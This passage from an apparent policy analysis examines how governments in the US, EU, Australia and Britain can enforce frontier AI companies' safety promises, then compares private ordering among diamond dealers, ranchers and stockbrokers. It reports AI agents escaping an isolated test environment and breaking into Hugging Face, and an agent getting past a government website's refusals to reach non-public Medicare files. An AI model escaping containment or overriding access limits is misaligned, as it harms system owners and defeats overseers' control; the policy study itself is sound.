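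The theory of the shadow of hierarchy raises the question of what the companies thought they were avoiding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits and tests before release, but they had not become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. In Segerson and Miceli's model, an industry offers little to avoid a law it thinks unlikely. The companies' modest offer fits this model, though they might have agreed to the same terms just to reassure the public.

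Lyon's account, in which governments use voluntary programs as a fallback, fits the sequence of events more closely, since the Accord followed a stalled draft order. If the companies miss their dates, or meet them and carry on as before, that would be poor evidence about how they would respond to a regulator that could fine them or stop a release.

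## Government powers over frontier AI in the United States

Congress has passed no law to regulate frontier AI companies, and President Trump has preferred to rely on their voluntary promises. Yet in June 2026 his administration took two of Anthropic's newest models off the market in a single evening. American officials have considerable power over these companies, but most of it comes from laws that legislators wrote for other purposes.

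### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic had let only selected partners use it. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter saying the company now needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

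The government acted after a researcher at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

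Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The first was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second was a regulation on technology that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use.

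It is doubtful that either covers what the department did. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department has also said that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it. The letter was also oddly broad, since it cited a rule about particular countries' military intelligence but restricted every foreign national. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal framework "facially plausible".

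One AI customer challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department had already begun talks with Anthropic, and on 26 June it let selected organisations use Mythos again. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had committed to look for security risks in Fable and deal with them, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*.

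Under this improvised power, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company obeyed even though it had a respectable legal argument, much as British factories once gave in to water inspectors who could rely only on trivial fines. Anthropic had recently filed to go public, so a long fight with the government would have come at a bad time.

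The threat may have influenced OpenAI too. On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government over new models. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed, although Gold quotes it as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". A request under a voluntary scheme is harder to refuse just after the government has shut down a competitor's product. This is some of the best evidence that a government threat has changed what a frontier AI company does, though OpenAI may also have had its own worries about the model.

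Making companies obey an order is easier than making them careful beforehand. A penalty encourages care only if careful companies are less likely to suffer it than careless ones. Suppose a suspension would cost a company $400 million. If a careless company has a 15 percent chance of being suspended and a careful one has a 10 percent chance, being careful saves only $20 million on average. If careful companies were never suspended, being careful would save $60 million on average.

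The Commerce Department had published no standard that Anthropic could have met to avoid the order. If officials did approve Fable before its release, the suspension resembled the false alarms that make compliance less attractive in the tit-for-tat game. Anthropic had also quarrelled with the administration over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. A company that thinks penalties depend on politics has more reason to seek allies in the White House than to improve its safeguards.

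Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. He wanted the government to rely on outside assessments and to protect companies from arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The June order included neither outside assessments nor these protections.

### False promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has firmer legal authority, but only over businesses that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Its investigation of AI companies became public one day after the White House Accord (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety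 failures*). FTC lawyers could use these to compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew.

The FTC can probably enforce some of the companies' safety promises. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger and then skips the test, it may have deceived them. But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. That is easier to show for a claim that a chatbot is safe for children than for a pledge about guarding model weights, which few customers have heard of.

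Even where the law against deception applies, it punishes false statements rather than low standards, so it can do little about vague promises. A company can also openly withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Making more promises exposes a company to more legal risk, so strict enforcement could lead companies to promise less.

The FTC can also pursue unfair practices when nobody has lied, but it must then show substantial harm to consumers. That is easier to show for a faulty product than for a small chance of a future catastrophe. For a first offence, the FTC usually orders the company to change the practice, with heavier penalties if the company breaks the order. Keith (2026) wrote on 1 October in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

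How hard the FTC would push is also uncertain. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. Trump has said the White House Accord is "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But this administration was willing to shut down Fable, so it may still coerce companies despite its dislike of binding rules.

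### California's law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that they must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it their assessments of catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish the results of their risk assessments. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

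This comes close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that nobody has to approve the company's rules. A company that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the reasons.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). In August 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* put the company's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. At about $7.4 million an hour, Anthropic would take in enough to pay the maximum penalty for one violation in about eight minutes, and for a hundred violations in less than fourteen hours. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, a single maximum penalty would equal about seventeen and a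 half hours of revenue.

The size of a penalty should depend more on what a company gains by breaking the rules than on its total revenue. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5 percent, and skipping a promised test would let the company release it a week earlier. The extra week would be worth about $62 million. If the government catches and punishes one such violation in four, the penalty would have to be about $250 million to cancel the expected gain.

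Other states have followed. Illinois has a frontier safety law, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The states' lawsuits

In July 2026, in the most serious accident so far, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and fraudulent business practices. News reports of the case mention these older laws but not SB 53.

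Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public by promising strict controls on its tests. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It said it had already strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on what happened. No court has tested the state's allegations.

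Bonta is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times, and if each time counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. If the court counted one violation for each of ten million misled customers, it would be $25 billion. A company can't safely ignore a risk that large, but the uncertainty makes it hard to decide how much to spend on avoiding it.

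The case also shows how little the state can find out by itself. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his complaint says that the company answered with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office. A lawsuit gives the state stronger means to demand documents, but the state needed some evidence to start one. Much of that evidence had come from OpenAI's own reports, so a company that disclosed less would have been harder to sue.

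Bonta's office does have some expertise. In late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). He has also shown that he will take on an important local industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

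Other states had already sued OpenAI, mainly over the safety of ChatGPT for its users. Florida sued first, in June. On 14 October, eight more states, with attorneys general from both parties, filed separate suits. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said they would not "hold our breath" for a federal law. The states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Ordering that under a consumer protection law would be a large step for a court.

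### The federal campaign against state rules

The federal government has been trying to limit states' efforts to regulate AI companies. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override state AI laws that conflict with them.

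Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that an executive order can't cancel a state law. His group also denies that the FTC has the authority it claims.

Still, a threat can work even when its legal force is doubtful. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. The state replaced the law before any court had ruled, and the new version mainly requires companies to give people notice. Butler's group says it drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but an AI company facing an expensive state rule can reasonably hope that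 the federal government will help remove it.

Congress could override state AI laws but has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to attach a ban to a defence bill also failed.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the leading bill in Congress, would supply much of what existing law lacks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of frontier models to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The government would license these reviewers and could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. That would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a lenient reviewer.

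The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would replace the disputed authority behind the Fable order with a clear one, and companies would know what kind of danger could trigger an emergency order.

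An emergency order is near the tip of the enforcement pyramid, and the bill's supporters are concerned about the measures below it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. A discussion draft published in June included penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At the maximum rate, a violation that lasted a year would cost $365 million, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue. That is still modest, but a penalty that grows each day gives the company a reason to end the violation.

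The bill as introduced would also have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version in which federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect the public more. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that the new version would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors.

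### What the 2026 elections changed

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. A bill like Trahan's now has a good chance of passing the House.

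The bill is much less likely to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, two thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

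The new version may also have weakened the case for a compromise, because it lets stronger state laws survive. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", and much of the industry wants a single federal rulebook to replace the state laws, so both would gain less from it. The bill may therefore win Democratic votes but lose Obernolte's support and Trump's signature. Congress could still attach AI rules to a larger bill that the president wants, as members of both parties were trying to do with chip exports in November.

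If the law can't pass under the current president, it can't take effect before 2029. Suppose a company counts a cost as 20% less for each year it is delayed, and gives the law an even chance of passing. It would then treat a $100 million cost two years away as $32 million today. Companies would have even less reason to act now if they expected to change their business completely by then.

The election will affect the government's access to information much sooner. Congressional committees can summon executives and demand documents without the president's agreement, and incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Committees can't impose fines, but their hearings can reveal problems that a company left out of its safety reports and give the FTC or a state attorney general grounds for a case.

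State governments may act faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships and have won full control of six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Iowa and Kansas are among the states suing OpenAI, so their new attorneys general will have to decide whether to continue those cases.

### Whether the threat is credible

Someone who thinks the threat is already strong enough can point to June, when Anthropic withdrew its best models within hours and OpenAI limited a release because the White House asked. The companies don't know which official will act next or how a court will count violations, and this uncertainty may make them more cautious than a clear but modest fine would. Beyond any penalty, a lawsuit takes up executives' time and brings bad publicity, which helped push the Australian freight company TNT to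 settle, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public.

A sceptic would reply that the events of June showed only that companies obey direct orders. Nobody has shown that these powers make companies spend more on precautions. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before California sued, so the lawsuit can't explain those changes, though fear of being sued might. SB 53's penalty is trivial for the largest companies, and officials still depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

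The table applies the five tests of a credible threat to the powers that exist in December 2026. It leaves out the FRONTIER Act, which is not law.

| Power | Legal power | Information | Willingness | Speed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Doubtful | Voluntary tests and tips | Shown in June, but perhaps selective | Hours | Very large |
| FTC | Clear for deception | Subpoenas | Investigating, with no case yet | Months or years | Usually an order first |
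| California's SB 53 | Clear | Companies' own reports | No reported case | Unproven | Small |
| State consumer and nuisance laws | Courts have yet to decide | Subpoenas, with disputed answers | Strong | Four months to sue in California, longer for a ruling | Uncertain, possibly very large |

No single power passes all five tests. Willingness to act is the easiest to find, at least among the states. Only export controls combine speed with large penalties, and their legal basis is the weakest. Getting information is a problem under every power, because no official has a right to inspect a model before its release.

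The sceptic has the better case on precautions that outsiders can't see, such as how closely a company watches its AI agents during tests. A company that neglects these precautions will probably save money for a long time before anyone finds out. The government threat is already strong for visible decisions, such as whether to release a model when officials object.

The powers also don't form a pyramid, because they are held by different officials, some of whom are working against each other. California can't escalate from a $1 million penalty to an export ban. The Justice Department might otherwise help it with a difficult case, but has orders to challenge state AI laws. Networked escalation would not help much, because California's most likely allies are other states, which can file more lawsuits but can't order a model off the market in an evening.

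## Government powers over frontier AI in the European Union and Australia

The European Union has given a single regulator the power to question a frontier AI company, test its models and fine it. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. These rules are the closest existing match to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but they lack several parts of his scheme.

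### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also look for weaknesses, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The risks include biological and nuclear incidents, hacking and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

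The Act lets companies largely choose how to do this. One way is to follow a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025 after consulting many interested parties. Under its safety chapter, a company writes its own safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act if it offers its models in Europe, whereas it could ignore a voluntary body such as SAFA.

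### The missing parts of Braithwaite's scheme

| Braithwaite's scheme | The EU's rules |
|---|---|
| The legislature sets a minimum standard | Partly. The Act lists duties but no acceptable level of risk |
| Each company writes its own rules | Yes, in its safety framework |
| Outsiders can comment on a company's rules | No, though they were consulted on the Code |
| A regulator approves the rules before they take effect | No. The AI Office can object later |
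| Company inspectors must report managers who overrule them | No. Staff may report violations confidentially |
| Public inspectors check the company's work | Yes. The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Breaking the company's own rules is an offence | Only if it also breaks the Act |

The most important gap is that the AI Office does not approve companies' frameworks. If a framework promises to pause development only "as appropriate", the AI Office has to either persuade the company to tighten the wording or show that the company is breaking the Act.

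One provision, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, comes closer to his idea. If the AI Office is worried about a model, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. The company may then offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make legally binding. The company would then be bound by a rule that it had proposed and a government had ratified, like the American mine operators with their roof plans. But the rule would cover only the risk under discussion, and the company would write it only after officials had become concerned.

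The AI Office's confidential whistleblower channel is a weak substitute for a duty to report, because a safety researcher at an AI company can legally stay silent and may do so to keep her job.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office's powers form a pyramid. It can start with informal talks, then formally request information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model and its source code for the evaluation. It can then request that the company reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

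The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company can be fined for withholding information, denying access to a model, ignoring a requested measure or breaking the Act's other rules. This makes it harder for a company to frustrate an inquiry by sending officials old blog posts, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

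For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. California's law allows up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of a company that skips a test to release a model a week early, the penalty had to be about $250 million to cancel the expected gain. The EU could impose that on any company with a turnover above about $8.3 billion. The fine is a weaker deterrent for fast-growing companies because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, the 3 percent maximum equals only 1 percent of its current revenue.

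The top of the pyramid is also weaker than it looks. After a series of accidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and that its strongest power is the fine. The text of the Act supports a position between the two, since the Commission may "request" a withdrawal and may fine a company that refuses.

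Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion earns €2 billion a year in Europe from one model. Withdrawing the model would cost more than three times the maximum fine, so the company might prefer to refuse the request and pay the fine, unless it expected a second fine or serious damage to its reputation. A request backed by a fine is therefore weaker than the loss of a licence, the sanction at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

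### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.) In one set, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training material nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

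Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the safety requests left out some developers already in close contact with the Commission. The AI Office was therefore using persuasion with companies that cooperated and formal powers with those that did not, much as advocates of responsive regulation recommend.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon received formal requests too. Both had briefed the Commission in July about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, and both had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October, the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about loss of control.

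On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies more questions about how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. She admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that it had learned of some incidents from the press. She also suspected that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report can't reveal incidents that a company has missed, so the regulator also needs to know how well the company monitors its agents.

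Euronews called these inquiries an investigation, but Virkkunen described opening investigations as a possible later step. News reports up to early December mention no fines or requests to withdraw a model under the general-purpose rules.

Some evidence suggests that the new powers helped officials get information. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still holding back Mythos. A spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By June, Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The approaching deadline may have prompted the offer, but Anthropic was also sharing the model with other selected partners. All the companies answered the August questions about safety, but none of this shows that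 they took more precautions.

### Pressure on American companies

The Act covers companies based outside the EU if they offer their models there. A company that earns a fifth of its €20 billion turnover in Europe would lose €4 billion a year by leaving, far more than the largest fine. It could more easily hold back one new model while it argued with the AI Office. Holding the model back would protect Europeans from some misuse of it, but not from an escaped agent, which can attack a European website from a test environment in California.

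According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. It can also call on the panel of 60 scientists, and the Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself. Forty specialists might be enough to audit the work of a few companies' safety teams, but they would struggle to repeat it. They also can't safely rely on that work without a rule that keeps the teams independent.

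The Commission's record under other laws gives some idea of how willing it is to punish large companies. Since 2023 it has opened more than a dozen cases under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, and some have lasted for years. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, it has fined only three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and Elon Musk's X (€120 million). Officials say that their decisions must hold up in court and that they would rather win improvements than collect fines. They recently dropped one case against Meta in return for concessions.

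The Commission also fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a law on competition in digital markets. President Trump responded by threatening tariffs, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In September, Google stopped favouring some of its own services in search results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The fine shows that the Commission will act against a powerful American company. The next fine may be harder to impose, because a tariff would hurt European exporters who have nothing to do with AI, and they would complain to their own governments.

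Slow enforcement may be a bigger weakness than timidity. Developers replace their best models within months, so a three-year case would end long after the model had gone out of use. A fine could still deter a company that expected to pay it, but it would come too late to stop a dangerous release.

### Models still in testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but nobody has settled whether a model's escape counts as such testing.

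The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Its earlier guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives this view some support. It describes an exception, which does not cover models with systemic risk, for models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes. However, that passage is about models built into a working system, and a model in a test may not have reached that stage.

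Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that a case-by-case approach did not give enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. Uuk's reading is sensible, but a company facing a large fine would have good reason to contest it in court. Until the question is settled, the EU's threat is weakest where outsiders have the most difficulty seeing a company's precautions.

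### Australia after the Medicare incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent tried to get data from an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The site refused it several times, but the agent found a way in. It reached non-public files and was able to write data to an internal server, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. Investigators have found no sign that it took personal information.

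OpenAI did not tell the government until September. It sent a message to a general email address that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government called the disclosure inadequate and ordered a rapid review.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced mandatory rules for frontier AI companies and a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to publish safety frameworks, manage serious risks, keep their models secure, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. The review also recommended a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

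This looks like a step up Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of strategies. Australia's earlier policy made each organisation responsible for dealing with the harms from its own AI, with targeted laws where necessary. The government decided to make reporting compulsory after a company took about three months to report a break-in. But in July, before it knew about the incident, the government had already promised national standards for AI and signalled that access to the Australian market would come with conditions, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. The incident probably made the plan stricter and more urgent, and may explain its emphasis on reporting.

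The plan also shows the free-rider problem with threatening a whole industry. OpenAI reported late, but Anthropic and Google would have to follow the new rules too.

Australia has no bill yet. The government expects to introduce one in early 2027, but it has not said which companies the rules would cover, when they would start or how large the penalties would be. The planned regulator does not exist, so it could not act if another agent broke into a government website. For now, Australia has only publicly threatened to legislate. The threat is believable because the prime minister has committed himself to it, but companies still have time to lobby for a weaker law.

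The rules on how the government may use information that companies volunteer about an incident are undecided, and they could affect how much the regulator learns. A parliamentary committee wanted limits on this use so that companies would report early and openly. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement did not mention these limits, but the government has agreed to explore something similar. Without limits, a company that finds a break-in nobody else has noticed may keep quiet, though overly generous ones could let a careless company escape punishment by confessing first. Braithwaite faced much the same choice over company inspectors' reports.

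### Britain and the Paris declaration

Britain has a well-regarded public body for testing frontier models, the AI Security Institute, but no frontier AI statute. The institute depends on companies for access and can't fine a company that ignores its findings. It could supply the information for a government backstop, but another authority would need the power to act on it.

In November, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce these promises. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

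## Private ordering without the state and the libertarian case

No government is prepared to enforce the promises that companies made in the Paris call, but the companies may keep them anyway. Diamond dealers, ranchers and stockbrokers have kept costly promises to one another with little help from officials, sometimes for generations. Scholars call this private ordering, because private parties make and enforce the rules without relying on the state. It is the strongest evidence against the claim that an industry needs a government threat to make it keep its promises.

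### Diamond dealers

A diamond dealer often hands over a stone and waits 30 or 60 days for payment. A dishonest buyer could easily disappear with something so small and valuable. Yet Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, found that New York's dealers had turned away from the courts because lawsuits are slow and damages are hard to predict.

The city's main trading club had 2,000 members, who had to agree to take disputes with one another to its arbitrators. Members filed about 150 complaints a year, but only 30 to 40 went to judgment. If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the case secret. If he hadn't paid within ten working days, it posted his photograph in the clubroom and told diamond exchanges around the world, which had agreed to enforce its judgments. It could also suspend him.

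Suppose a dealer owes $100,000 for a stone and earns $60,000 a year from his trade. If he values each year's earnings at 80% of the previous year's, the earnings he would lose from next year on are worth $240,000 to him, so he pays. The club contributes mainly by spreading news of a default. If only the cheated seller knew about it, and that seller accounted for a tenth of the dealer's business, the dealer would lose just $24,000 and do better to keep the stone without paying.

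The courts still have a part in this system. A New York court will refuse to hear a dispute that members have agreed to arbitrate, and it can turn the arbitrators' award into an ordinary court judgment. Dealers rarely ask for a judgment, since the publicity would badly damage the loser's reputation. But knowing that the winner could ask for one gives the loser another reason to pay.

The dealers were also subject to a private authority. The De Beers cartel, which then controlled at least 80 percent of the world's rough diamonds, sold them by the box at prices it would not negotiate. It monitored its buyers, gave better stones to those who followed its rules, and stopped inviting any who refused a box.

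Bernstein (2001) described a private legal system in the cotton trade similar to the one in the diamond trade. It has lasted since the mid-1800s through sharp price swings and large changes in public law.

### Ranchers and stray cattle

Ellickson (1986) studied what happens in rural Shasta County, California, when one person's cattle wander onto another's land. By law, a cattle owner in the county's "closed range" areas had to pay for the damage even if he had been careful, while an owner in "open range" areas usually owed nothing unless the victim had put up a proper fence.

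The difference had little effect on how neighbours behaved. In both areas they expected an owner to look after his animals, and they enforced this through gossip and small reprisals. Every landowner in the study had found someone else's livestock on his land at least once, but the stakes were usually low. Victims thought the lost grass trivial if the owner collected his cattle within a day or two.

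This method has limits. When one newcomer let his cattle roam, the local cattlemen did not even hold a planned meeting about him. They would use only informal pressure, and a witness told a county hearing that this wouldn't work on a man who had not lived there long. People also turned to the legal system when a car or truck hit a cow, because those accidents could involve strangers, insurance companies and larger sums. According to a review, *Order without Lawyers*, the ranchers prided themselves on settling their own problems, except when rustlers stole their animals.

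Ellickson did not choose his 73 interviewees at random, so his study can't show how common such arrangements are. According to *The Irrelevance of Law*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, his thesis is that close-knit groups tend to develop rules that serve the welfare of their own members. The thesis doesn't cover the welfare of people outside the group.

### Early stock exchanges

Stockbrokers are a better comparison with AI companies, because the public had more reason to fear fraud from them. According to the Mercatus Center, governments in Amsterdam, London and New York at first refused to enforce many of the brokers' contracts, but trading thrived.

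London's brokers left the Royal Exchange in 1698 and met in coffeehouses, chiefly Jonathan's. Stringham (2002), in *The Emergence of the London Stock Exchange as a Self-Policing Club*, describes how they dealt with people who didn't pay. At first they banned defaulters, whom they called "lame ducks". Some came back and traded with people who didn't know their history, so the brokers wrote defaulters' names on a blackboard.

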